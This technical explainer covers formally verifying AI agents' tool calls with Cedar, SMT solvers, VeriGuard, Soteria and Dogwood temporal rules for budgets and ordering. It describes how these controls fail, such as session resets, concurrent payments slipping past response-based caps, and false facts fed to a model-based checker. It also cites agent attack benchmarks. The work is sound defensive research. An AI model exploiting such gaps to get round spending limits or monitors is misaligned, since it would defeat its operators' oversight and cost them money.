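AWS's refund rule makes a good example. Let policy A allow refunds of $500 or less and policy B allow refunds of less than $500, with everything else the same. To find a refund that A allows and B denies, the solver gets two statements:

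```
amount <= 500
not (amount < 500)
```

The second statement means that the amount is at least 500, so both can hold only if it is exactly 500. The solver returns "sat" with `amount = 500`, and the analysis turns this into a complete request, a $500 refund that the two policies decide differently. The opposite question is whether B allows anything that A denies:

```
amount < 500
not (amount <= 500)
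```

No number is both below and above 500, so the answer is "unsat". A is therefore more permissive than B, and the only difference between them is a refund of exactly $500. Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits, which allows about 18 quintillion values, so a program that tried amounts at random would almost never try $500.

The same method catches changes that people misread. In AWS's blog post, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and someone narrows the exception to orders of more than 200. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, so the change loosens the policy, even though adding a condition looks like a restriction. The comparison labels the new policy "More permissive". Other policy languages are gaining similar tools. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier for a language called CEL. In one example, an engineer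 assumes that every network port is either at most 80 or above 1024, and the verifier returns port 81 as a counterexample.

Cutler and colleagues designed the translation to be sound, meaning that if the analysis finds no difference, none exists, and complete, meaning that every difference it reports corresponds to a request that could really occur. Completeness requires a constraint on group membership, because Cedar lets users and groups belong to other groups but doesn't allow cycles. Without that constraint, the solver could return a counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Applying the constraint to all teams can make the solver run out of time or return "unknown", so their compiler applies it only to the users and groups that the policies refer to, which is always a finite list. On policies from three example applications, translating and solving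 took 75 milliseconds on average. In 2024 they had proved soundness and completeness on paper and were still working on the Lean proofs. A later paper, *SymCert*, presents a version of the compiler verified in Lean, along with a verified program that turns the solver's answers into concrete requests.

None of this would have flagged AWS's refund rule by itself, because the comparison needs two formal policies and the requirement of "$500 or less" is an English sentence. AgentCore also checks single rules for signs of a mistake, such as a condition that can never be true, like one requiring a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". The test `< 500` shows no such sign because it is a sensible limit, though the wrong one. Someone has to write the intended limit separately in Cedar before a solver can find the difference. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea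 by having a reviewer approve small formal statements first.

### What Cedar leaves out

Cedar can support these proofs because its designers kept the language small. It has no loops, so every evaluation finishes. It stores nothing between requests, so the same rules, data and request always give the same decision. AWS's *Limitations* adds that decimals have at most four places and that text patterns can use only a simple wildcard, which is too weak to check the format of most account numbers.

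In the version that Cutler and colleagues describe, a rule is also limited in its arithmetic. It can add and subtract whole numbers but can multiply only by a constant, so it can require a fee of at most 2% of the payment, as `fee * 50 <= amount`. It can't limit the cost of an order when the tool takes a quantity and a unit price, because that means multiplying two parameters. The firm would have to add a parameter for the total and make the tool reject a total that doesn't match.

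AgentCore further limits what a rule can refer to. Software that uses Cedar directly can supply its own data with each request, such as a supplier's open invoice. In AgentCore, a plain Cedar rule gets only the caller's identity, the tool's parameters and the time, so it cannot compare a payment with the firm's accounts. The caller's identity is more reliable than the parameters because it comes from a login token that the model can't alter, whereas the model writes every parameter.

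Cutler and colleagues found Cedar expressive enough for their three example applications, which handle document sharing, code hosting and to-do lists. The rules in these applications cover who may open or edit what, and a decision about one request rarely depends on the one before. A weekly spending total, however, depends on earlier payments, and plain Cedar in AgentCore has no record of them. AWS has added Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, for rules that depend on earlier calls.

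## Proving that a call or a whole plan obeys the rules

A Cedar rule gives a definite answer because it tests only values that come with the request. An airline's cancellation policy is harder to apply. A customer's right to cancel can depend on when she booked, her cabin, whether she has insurance and whether the airline has already cancelled a flight, and the agent may know only some of this when it makes the call. Winston and colleagues use an SMT solver for such decisions.

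### How a solver decides one call

Before the agent runs, a domain expert writes the policy as logical statements, with help from a language model. For each tool, the expert also lists the values the checker must fill in and names a permission variable, such as `cancel_allowed`, that has to be true for the call to go ahead. When the agent proposes a cancellation, the checker takes four steps:

1. It loads the policy's statements.
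2. A language model reads the conversation and the call's parameters and fills in the values, such as the hours since booking. The checker adds these as facts.
3. The checker adds the statement that `cancel_allowed` is true.
4. It asks the solver whether all the statements can be true together. If the answer is "sat", the call runs. If it is "unsat", the checker blocks the call.

Suppose the airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. One machine-made translation expressed this as an implication. If a customer asks to cancel a booking made 30 hours ago, the solver gets roughly this:

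```
hours <= 24  implies  cancel_allowed      (the rule)
hours = 30                                (the fact)
cancel_allowed                            (what the call needs)
```

The solver returns "sat", so the cancellation goes through. An implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. At 30 hours the first half is false, so the rule holds whether `cancel_allowed` is true or false, and the solver can set it to true. This rule can never block a cancellation, however old the booking. The airline meant that cancellation is allowed only within 24 hours, and a human reader infers the "only" without noticing.

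### Satisfiable or entailed

The checker can catch this error by asking a stricter question than whether permission is compatible with the rules and facts. It can ask whether permission is entailed, meaning that it follows from them in every case they leave open. Write R for the rules, F for the facts and p for the permission variable:

- p is compatible if R ∧ F ∧ p is satisfiable.
- p is entailed if R ∧ F ∧ ¬p is unsatisfiable.

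The second test looks for a case in which permission fails. If there is none, permission holds in every case. This is the usual way to prove a statement with Z3. *Propositional Logic*, a chapter of a guide to the solver, introduces the method by proving that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r.

For the 30-hour booking, the solver finds a case in which `cancel_allowed` is false, so the rule doesn't entail permission and the checker blocks the call. For a booking made 12 hours ago, the rule forces `cancel_allowed` to be true, so the solver finds no such case and the call runs.

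Another remedy is to fix the rule, so that `cancel_allowed` is true exactly when `hours <= 24`. The table compares the two remedies.

| Hours since booking | "Implies" rule, compatible? | "Implies" rule, entailed? | "Exactly when" rule, compatible? | "Exactly when" rule, entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| 30 | allow | block | block | block |
| unknown | allow | block | allow | block |

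The better rule handles the 30-hour booking under either question. But if nobody has looked up the booking time, the compatibility question still allows the cancellation, because the solver can set the missing time to five hours ago. The entailment question extends deny by default to missing facts, so it is safer for actions that are hard to undo.

The drawback is over-blocking, or refusing calls that the rules allow. A customer who booked this morning gets a refusal until the agent looks up her reservation. That usually takes only one more tool call, but some facts aren't in any database. For example, an insured passenger may qualify only if she is cancelling because of illness, so the agent has to ask her why she is cancelling.

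The stricter check passes an action only if the policy entails that it is permitted, so the policy must also state what is allowed. If the expert writes only that no one may cancel after 24 hours, the checker blocks every cancellation, even one made after five minutes, because nothing in the policy permits it. Whoever translates the policy therefore has to know which check will be used.

Missing facts don't always matter. If the airline also lets any business-class passenger cancel, the solver can prove that a business-class customer may cancel even if the time of her booking is missing. The firm's checker could apply its weekly limit in the same way. If the bank is slow to report and the firm knows only that it has spent at most $3,000, a payment of $1,800 would still keep the total under $5,000.

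The entailment test also allows a call when the recorded facts contradict each other. Suppose the language model records both that the booking is 30 hours old and that the customer made it within the last day. No case fits both facts, so the test finds no case in which permission fails. The checker should therefore first make sure that the rules and facts are consistent. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*, the reference page for a service that checks text against formal rules, lists "impossible" as a separate result from "valid", "invalid" and "satisfiable".

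An agent's checker could use the same four results. "Valid" would let the call run, and "invalid" would mean that the policy forbids it. After "satisfiable", the agent would find the missing fact and try again. "Impossible" would send the case to a person. *Basic Commands*, another chapter of the guide, explains that Z3 can also return "unknown" when it can't settle a question. The checker should treat that result as a refusal when the call is a payment.

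### The facts come from a language model

The answer to either question can be wrong if a fact is misread. In Winston and colleagues' system, GPT-4o extracts the facts from the conversation. Suppose the firm has paid $3,800 and the third supplier falsely writes that an earlier $1,800 transfer bounced. If GPT-4o then records `spent = 2000`, the solver correctly proves from that figure that another $1,900 fits under the limit, and the firm ends up paying $5,700 in total.

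A checker that reads the database is harder to fool. In one airline task from *τ²-Bench*, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) puts short Python functions in front of the airline's tools. The cancellation function reads the reservation record and ignores what the customer said. The agent handled the task correctly in all 16 runs with these functions, and in at most one of 16 without them.

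Winston and colleagues tested their checker on all 50 airline tasks, with a 1,242-word policy and 13 tools. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and each task ran four times. Among calls that changed the database, the checker cut the invalid share from about half to 29%. The agent also made somewhat fewer correct calls, and its success rate rose only slightly. Consistency improved most clearly. Between one trial and four, the success rate fell by 26% with the checker and by 40% without it.

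The remaining invalid calls all either passed the solver's check or used tools listed as needing no check. Gaps in the rules and misread facts could both explain this, and the paper doesn't separate them. Automatic translation had also left many rules too loose, so the researchers ran the benchmark to find those rules and then repaired them. A policy that hadn't been tuned on the same tasks would probably do worse.

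### Proving the checker's code in advance

A solver that runs at every call repeats much of the same reasoning. The alternative is to write the checker as an ordinary program, prove it correct once, and then run it on each call.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, do this with Python. From a request in ordinary language, one model writes a policy function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason, and another writes the conditions the function must meet. The system looks for ambiguities, which the user can settle, and tests the function on generated cases. Then Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove

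{pre} policy {post}

This notation, called a Hoare triple, means that if the condition `pre` holds when the function starts, `post` holds when it finishes. For the firm, `post` might be that the function returns "deny" whenever the amount exceeds 5,000. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible amount. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the code.

The proof shows that the code matches the conditions, but a language model wrote the conditions too. For example, it might write that the function returns "allow" whenever the amount is at most 5,000. A function that always returns "allow" meets this condition, so the mistake in the 24-hour rule can recur in the conditions and the proof can still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking that the conditions express what she meant. A language model also fills in the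 function's arguments at run time, as in Winston and colleagues' system.

VeriGuard's results don't show how much the proof itself contributes. On Agent Security Bench, a test suite of attacks on agents, the full system stopped every attack for all four models tested. But when the researchers added its parts one by one, successful attacks had fallen to zero before they added formal verification. A plain language model asked to judge each action also stopped every attack, though it interfered more with legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 40.2% of its tasks under that judge and 63.3% under VeriGuard. A proof protects against rare inputs that neither the attacks nor the tests include, so this kind of benchmark would hardly measure its value.

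*interwhen* (2026) takes a similar approach with Lean. A model writes a specification for each rule, then a checking function and a proof that the function is consistent with the specification. In the paper's example, a function checks where a refund is going just before the agent cancels an order.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes using Lean to check every action of a financial agent. Compliance officers write rules, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the day's available capital, and Harmonic's theorem-proving model, Aristotle, translates them into Lean. When the agent proposes a trade, software turns the proposal into a conjecture that the trade obeys all the rules. The trade goes ahead only if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts a proof of that conjecture. This is another entailment check, and the design labels a trade that can't be proved compliant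 "refuted". That label is too strong, because failing to prove a statement doesn't disprove it.

One attraction is that the firm would keep a proof for each trade, which an examiner could recheck without trusting the firm's software. So far this is a design and a roadmap, with no measured results. Rashie's figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from AWS's tests of Cedar, which measure how long Cedar's Lean model takes to evaluate a request. Evaluating a request involves no search for a proof, so the figure is little help in estimating how long a trade would wait. A proof is easy to find for the 10% rule, but multiplication checks that rule just as easily.

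### Checking a plan before the first call

All these checkers examine a call just before the agent makes it, which can be too late. The firm's agent may pay two invoices before the checker blocks the third, so the order of the payments determines which supplier waits. If the agent had first planned all three payments, the owner could have seen the $5,700 total and chosen which supplier would wait.

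He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, require the agent to write a plan first and verify it before any tool runs. The plan is a guarded transition system, a kind of flowchart. Each state is a stage of the work, each transition can call a tool, and a guard is a condition that must hold for a transition to happen. This is their cancellation example, slightly simplified:

```
LOOKUP:     resv = get_reservation(id)            then CHECK_AGE
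CHECK_AGE:  hours = hours_since(resv.booked_at)   then DECIDE
DECIDE:     if hours <= 24                        then CANCEL
            otherwise                             then REFUSE
CANCEL:     cancel_reservation(id)                then DONE
```

The plan follows the 24-hour rule, but the airline also forbids cancelling a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it, and the plan doesn't check for that.

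To find such errors, the verifier works out what must be true at each state. It starts with the plan's inputs and follows the arrows. A guard adds its condition, and a tool call adds whatever the tool's contract promises about the result. A contract consists of a precondition on a tool's inputs and a postcondition on its output. Where two paths meet, the verifier keeps both possibilities. At `CANCEL`, for example, it knows that `hours` is at most 24 and that `resv` came from the lookup. Dafny then tries to prove three properties:

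- **Tool contracts.** What the verifier knows at each call implies the tool's precondition. A payment tool might require a positive amount, for instance.
- **Progress.** Some run can reach every state, and at every state before the end at least one guard must hold. If the guards at `DECIDE` were `hours < 24` and `hours > 24`, a booking exactly 24 hours old would leave the plan stuck.
- **Policy compliance.** Every run the plan allows obeys every rule about the sequence of calls.

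For policy compliance, the verifier keeps imaginary records that exist only in the proof. They log each relevant call with its inputs, result and position in the sequence, and they track which tool results each value depends on. The rule about flown flights becomes a statement about these logs:

∀c ∈ Cancel. ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

The statement means that before every cancellation c, there is a check c′ on the same reservation that found no flown flights. The verifier tests this wherever the plan can end. On the path through `CANCEL`, the log contains one cancellation and no checks, so the statement is false. Dafny reports the error, and the system rejects the plan. The model gets a message naming the rule and has up to eight retries. The repaired plan needs both a call to the check and a guard that leads to `REFUSE` if the check finds a flown flight.

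A plan passes only if the rules hold for every result the tools could return, so the check is entailment applied to a whole task. The proof assumes the contracts describe the tools correctly. If the real `hours_since` returned days instead of hours, the plan would still pass and then cancel three-week-old bookings. The plans also can't contain loops.

Long plans that pass verification are hard for models to generate, so He et al. provide a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding. The verifier treats each sub-plan like a tool with a contract. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

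### During the run

Verifying a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. In its usual mode, Soteria lets the agent call any tool, so a monitor also checks each call. The monitor adds the proposed call to the trace and tests the rules that mention that tool. If the agent tries to cancel without the flown-flight check, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message to run the check first. The agent can try again once the check has succeeded. The monitor needs no solver because the trace is a finite list of known values, so it can test "there is an earlier check" by searching that list. After each call, the monitor also compares the result with the tool's contract. If they disagree, it aborts the run, because the proof about the plan then rests on a false assumption.

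In a stricter mode, the agent may make only the calls that the plan allows in the current state. This suits high-stakes work but blocks harmless requests. For example, if a customer asks about a second reservation halfway through a cancellation, the agent cannot look it up.

Planning also helps with rules that require an action to happen eventually, which a monitor can't enforce by blocking calls. One rule in the tests, for example, requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria proves that every successful path through the plan includes the required read. If the agent strays from the plan and skips the read, the monitor detects this when the task ends.

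### Recovering from a block

A bare refusal often leaves an agent without a clear next step. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the checker repeatedly blocked a forbidden call with the same refusal, and the agent failed the task in all five trials.

Miculicich and colleagues tested five ways of responding to a violation, with Gemini 2.5 Flash on Agent Security Bench. The figures are averages over four kinds of attack.

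| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action and continue | 0% | 38.1% |
| Halt the tool call and return nothing | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain the violation and halt the call | 0% | 63.3% |

Blocking the call provides the safety, but most of the completed tasks depend on the explanation given with the block. The explanation made the most difference when the attacker's instruction was in the user's own prompt. In that case, the agent completed 0.3% of tasks when the call was halted without an explanation and 50.5% when it was halted with one.

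When the answer is "unsat", a solver can supply part of the explanation by returning an unsatisfiable core, a small set of statements that cannot all be true. For the corrected 24-hour rule, the core would be the rule, the fact that the booking is 30 hours old, and the requirement that the cancellation be allowed. Winston and colleagues put this core in the agent's next prompt. The core identifies the conflict but doesn't show how to resolve it.

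Soteria suggests an alternative to a blocked call by showing the agent the steps still open in its plan. As results arrive, the system removes branches that no longer apply. If none of the remaining steps helps, the agent has to rely on its own reasoning.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) derives its advice from the rules, without asking the agent for a plan. It treats the task as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the outside world determines the results. Before the agent starts, the system computes which calls would rule out a compliant finish and which would bring one closer. For example, a company's travel manual might require the agent to check the distance before booking a train. If the agent tries to book first, the system returns the rule and the exact distance check to make. If only a parameter is wrong, the solver looks for a permitted value, such as economy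 class when the traveller has no urgent reason to fly business. The system also prevents the agent from finishing while a duty remains open, up to a limit on the number of calls.

Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded in all five trials of a task. On 44 tasks adapted from the airline suite, the advice raised this rate from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The standard errors are seven or eight percentage points, so only the first gain is clear. The system covers tool calls and can't yet handle tasks in which the agent must talk with a customer.

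Parameter values that the solver suggests need the same caution as automatic repair, because a suggested payment can satisfy every rule and still underpay a supplier.

### What verified plans added

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from *τ²-Bench*, and 43 from Toolathlon, a suite of longer jobs involving files and documents. They compared it with an agent that had only the written policy and with three existing guardrail systems. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any formal rule. Each cell gives the best alternative's success rate, then Soteria's.

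| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria broke no rules in any of these runs, but the monitor and the scoring use the same rules, so that result needs careful interpretation. The comparison also depends on whether success requires following the rules. On Toolathlon, Opus without a guardrail completed 30.2% of tasks, compared with Soteria's 18.6%, but Opus broke a rule in most of them.

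These figures come from one attempt per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a lower retry limit. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, the best alternative, averaged 48.0%. Their confidence intervals overlapped, so the ten-point gain in the table is doubtful. The gains of 30 to 40 points for the two Claude models are too large to attribute to chance.

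The proof seems to explain little of the improvement. The researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, not verified | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Plus verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Plus sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Plus monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

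Verifying the plan barely changed either number, presumably because agents strayed from plans that had passed. The monitor removed the violations. With Gemini, the agent completed 62% of tasks both with and without the monitor, but without it, many of those completions broke a rule.

Plans also help by prompting the agent to act, a benefit unrelated to proof. In the retail tasks that required a change to an order, Opus without a guardrail made the expected change 57% of the time, and it handed 23 tasks to a human. In one of these, it looked up everything it needed for an exchange but did not make the exchange. With Soteria, it always made the expected change.

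Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and there the cost per task fell from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps. People also spent a few hours on each suite checking and correcting the formal rules.

### When a comparison is enough

If every value is known and the rule is a fixed combination of tests, ordinary code gives the same decision on a single call as a solver, runs faster and is easier to read. Reddy and colleagues' four Python functions raised GPT-4o mini's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second test with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. Winston and colleagues got a smaller improvement from a solver, but the models and set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison.

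Checks written in plain code can still be wrong. The function that checks cancellations blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but the one for baggage blocked 42, and 40 of those were calls that the task needed. The functions also let a call through if the check itself crashes, which is tolerable in a benchmark but wrong for payments. They work only for rules that can be checked using the database and the call's parameters. Extra checks brought no benefit where the tools already enforced the rules, as in the retail tasks.

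A solver is useful when a question covers many cases at once. For example, it can check whether a call is safe whatever the missing facts turn out to be, whether every path through a plan obeys the rules, or whether two policies ever disagree. It can also find which parameter values the rules would allow. Most of these questions come up before the agent starts work, when a delay of a few seconds does no harm.

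The firm's weekly limit needs only `amount > 0` and `spent + amount <= 5000`. If `spent` is uncertain, the checker can use its highest possible value and get the same result as a solver's entailment check, because more past spending can only make the limit harder to meet. A policy like the airline's has no obvious single worst case, because one missing fact may matter only if another is false, so a solver is the safer way to check it.

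## Limiting totals, counts and the order of actions

The Cedar rule for `transfer` lets through all three of the firm's invoices because it checks each one separately. Lowering the limit to $1,900 would block the $2,000 invoice but still allow any number of $1,900 payments. To hold the total to $5,000, the checker needs a record of earlier transfers and a rule that can add them up.

AWS released Dogwood, a language for such rules, in August 2026, according to the AWS Open Source Blog. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and forbid rules still override permit rules. Dogwood adds a `when temporal` clause, whose conditions can refer to the agent's past actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that the interpreter evaluates the temporal condition from the history and passes the result to Cedar, which then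 decides as usual.

### Events and operators

AgentCore's gateway keeps the history. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists three kinds of event that a tool call can produce:

- A **request** event carries the parameters of the call the agent asked to make.
- A **response** event appears when the tool returns successfully, and also carries the results.
- An **error** event appears when the gateway denies the call or the tool reports a failure.

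Rules refer to these events through four operators.

| Operator | Meaning | Use at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly within 1h E` | E happened at some point in the last hour | pay only after a recent approval |
| `A since within 1h E` | E happened in the last hour, and A has been true ever since | one payment per approval |
| `count` | the number of matching events | at most three transfers in ten minutes |
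| `sum` | the total of one parameter over matching events | the $5,000 budget |

### The budget as a running total

Adapted from AWS's example of a cumulative budget, with amounts in cents, the firm's rule looks like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PaymentTarget___transfer",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway id>"
) when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long). (
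    (sum cents for (cents: Long), (t: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"PaymentTarget___transfer"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.amount: cents
        } && tp(t)
      )
    )) == spent && spent > 500000
  )
};
```

The innermost part matches each transfer request and records its amount, `cents`, and its place in the history, `t`. The rule adds up the amounts from the last 24 hours and forbids the call if the total exceeds $5,000. The total includes the request that the gateway is deciding on, so the firm's three requests bring it to $1,800, $3,800 and then $5,700, and the gateway denies the third. The Cedar permit rule is still needed, since a forbid rule permits nothing by itself.

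The `t` looks redundant, but without it the budget would probably fail on equal payments. Logic languages often compute a sum over a set, and a set contains each item only once. Potassco's *how do sum aggregates work* (2017) shows this in answer-set programming, a related kind of logic language, where two conditions that supply the same item add its value once. If the firm had three invoices of $2,000 each, the set of amounts would be {2000} and the total would stay at $2,000 however many the agent paid. Adding the time point makes the items different:

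{(2000, t₁), (2000, t₂), (2000, t₃)}, with a total of 6,000.

The rule covers only the tool it names. If the agent can also buy things with a `purchase` tool, the total needs to include those payments too.

### Transfers sent at the same moment

Agents often issue several tool calls at once, and then it matters whether the rule adds up requests or responses. AWS demonstrates the problem with three $2,000 transfers and a $5,000 cap. The table shows the transfers in order, assuming that the response-based rule also adds the amount of the current call.

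| Step | Completed earlier | Total by responses | Decision | Total by requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer A arrives | $0 | $2,000 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| Transfer B arrives | $0 | $2,000 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| Transfer C arrives | $0 | $2,000 | allow | $6,000 | deny |
| The bank finishes | | $6,000 paid | | $4,000 paid | |

No payment has completed when the decisions are made, so a rule that sums responses checks each transfer as if it were the only one. The two rules differ by a single word and give the same result whenever the agent waits for each payment to finish, so a test that sends one transfer at a time would not reveal the error.

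Summing requests works because the gateway decides on one request at a time within a session, as AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) notes.

### Failed and refused payments

The drawback of counting requests is that failed payments use up the budget. Suppose the bank rejects the $1,800 transfer because of a temporary fault and the agent sends it again. The counted total is now $3,600. Paying the $2,000 invoice would bring it to $5,600, so the gateway denies the payment, although only $1,800 has left the account.

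An error may mean only that the connection dropped after the bank had paid, so returning the money to the budget after an error can lead to overspending. MetaMask's *outflow policy* describes a crypto wallet that adds a transaction to its 24-hour total only after confirmation. A failed transaction then uses none of the budget, but several sent together could exceed the limit unless the wallet handles them one by one. If the budget must never be exceeded, it is safer to count each payment when it is requested and have a person sort out the occasional payment blocked by mistake.

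It is less clear whether requests that the gateway refuses count toward the total. AWS's guide says request events are recorded "for each authorized request", whereas AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* counts denied attempts too. If they count, an agent that tries to pay the third invoice three times raises the recorded total to $9,500. The gateway would then refuse even a $1,200 payment that fits the budget, until the earlier requests are a day old. A refused request for a negative amount would also wrongly lower the total. The firm can find out whether refused requests count by sending a transfer that the gateway will refuse and then a small one that still fits the budget.

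### Thresholds and what the rule adds up

The budget example in AWS's guide forbids transfers when `total >= 3000`, where the total includes the current request. The third of three $1,000 transfers would bring the total to exactly $3,000, so the gateway denies it and the agent can spend only $2,000. The guide states this result, and the rule is correct if the total must stay below $3,000. If the budget is "up to $3,000", the same rule leaves a third of it unusable with these transfers. AWS's article on translating written policies uses `>` for a $50,000 cap, which is correct if the total may reach the cap but not exceed it.

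A more serious mistake appears in the banking example in AWS's article on securing agents, which is meant to limit trades in one session to a total of $60,000. The printed rule adds up a `cost` parameter from requests to `get_market_price`, the tool that looks up prices, so it never counts the trades. A table below the rule shows the intended behavior: a $30,000 trade is refused after $37,000 of earlier trades. Validation against the schema should catch the error if the price tool has no `cost` parameter, but if it has one, the rule is valid and fails to limit trading.

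A budget can also be shared among payees or set separately for each. The payment platform Dakota offers both and warns that people confuse them. Under a shared monthly cap of 10,000, three payees can receive 10,000 in total, but under a monthly cap of 10,000 per payee they can receive 30,000. In Dogwood, a separate budget for each supplier requires one extra condition in the event pattern, `input.to: context.input.to`, which restricts the sum to earlier transfers to the same supplier. The firm's rule must omit this condition, or each of the three suppliers could receive $5,000.

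### When the total starts again

The history covers one session, and the application that calls the gateway chooses the session's ID. A new ID starts a new total, so AWS's guide warns that a limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a determined caller. An owner can also reset the total without trying to evade the limit, because AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends a new ID for each conversation, and opening a second chat therefore gives the agent another $5,000.

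For daily budgets, AWS suggests giving each user one stable session ID. But the gateway also separates histories by the caller's login, so the owner and her bookkeeper would each have a separate budget. The rule can't add up totals across sessions, however it is worded. AWS advises against using one session ID for everyone because it would mix users' actions, but a firm-wide budget has to count those actions together. The firm could do this by having its agent make all payments under one login and one fixed session ID.

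Even that total can restart, because adding or updating any temporal rule ends the open sessions and the new ones begin with an empty history, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. If the firm changes its approval rule at noon, the agent starts the afternoon with a full budget again.

The longest window is 24 hours, so the owner can't set the limit they probably meant, or a monthly one. A budget of $5,000 in any 24 hours allows about $35,000 in a week. The Dogwood rule stops the $5,700 only if the agent pays all three invoices within a day. The window is also rolling, so a payment at 3 p.m. on Monday drops out of the total at 3 p.m. on Tuesday. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add calendar-based windows.

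A firm that sets a weekly or monthly budget should track the total in the payment service that holds its money. The service can enforce the cap itself, as Dakota does with its monthly caps, and its total doesn't depend on an agent's session. The service can also include its own fees in the total. Dakota, for example, counts a payment of 100 with a fee of 10 as 110.

### Limiting how often and in what order

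A limit on the number of calls has the same form as the budget, with `count` in place of `sum`. In AWS's example, the rule forbids a transfer when the count for the last five minutes exceeds three, so the gateway denies the fourth. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an open-source AWS sandbox that checks an agent's commands, code, tool calls and network traffic against Dogwood rules. One rule lets an agent post to Slack three times in ten minutes. The fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can respond by waiting.

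All of the sandbox's checkpoints record events in the same history, so a rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a customer file, whether the agent read it with a shell command or a Python script. The exception is files to which the user has granted direct access, because reading them isn't recorded.

With `count`, the gateway checks how many approvals there were but not who gave them, so one manager who approves twice satisfies a rule meant to require two managers.

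For rules about order, `formerly within` is often enough. It can require that a transfer follow an approval from the last hour. The approval tool also needs a permit rule, because if the gateway denies the approval call, the history contains an error event and the transfer stays blocked.

A plain "approved in the last hour" rule lets one approval cover any number of payments. To use up the approval, AWS's guide combines `since` with a negation. In shortened form, the condition on a transfer is:

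```
!transfer::response since within 1h approve::response
```

The condition holds if an approval came back within the last hour and no transfer has completed since. Once one transfer completes, the next needs a new approval.

But the condition checks responses, so it has the same weakness as a budget that sums them. If the agent sends two transfers immediately after one approval, neither has received a response when the gateway decides, so both go through. Replacing `response` with `request` for transfers would block them all, because the current request would match the condition and cancel its own approval. The firm could instead add a rule that forbids a second transfer request within a minute of the first, which closes the gap if the bank always replies faster than that. It could also require the approval to match the payment's amount and recipient, so that only an identical second payment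 could go through.

*Sapien* (2026) instead uses a policy that describes the complete sequences of calls that are allowed. The policy is written in an extended form of regular expressions, the notation programmers use for text patterns. A call may run only if adding it to the calls so far produces the beginning of an allowed sequence. This suits a fixed procedure such as "look up, approve, pay", but is more awkward for an agent that does many unrelated jobs, because the policy has to cover every useful order.

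### The loss of automated analysis

Cedar's tools for comparing two policies over every possible request do not cover temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. Temporal conditions are plausibly harder to analyze because a request has a fixed list of parameters, while a history of actions can have any length.

Cedar's analysis can no longer help the firm catch the kind of mistake described above. It can't show, for example, that `>=` and `>` give different results for three transfers of $1,000. The firm has to test sequences of calls itself, including calls sent together and totals that land exactly on the limit. AgentCore can also run a temporal rule in a mode that only logs its decisions, so the firm can see what the rule would have blocked before enforcing it.

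In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that checks rules for conflicts before deploying them to AgentCore or Strands Box. It also shows which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) mentions no analysis of temporal conditions, so the gap may remain.

### Enforcing order while the model writes

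*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks a tool call as it is being generated, whereas a gateway checks the finished call. Agent-C's rules use words such as `Before`, `After` and `Seq`. A shop can require, for example, that the agent look up the customer and confirm that an order belongs to her before opening the order.

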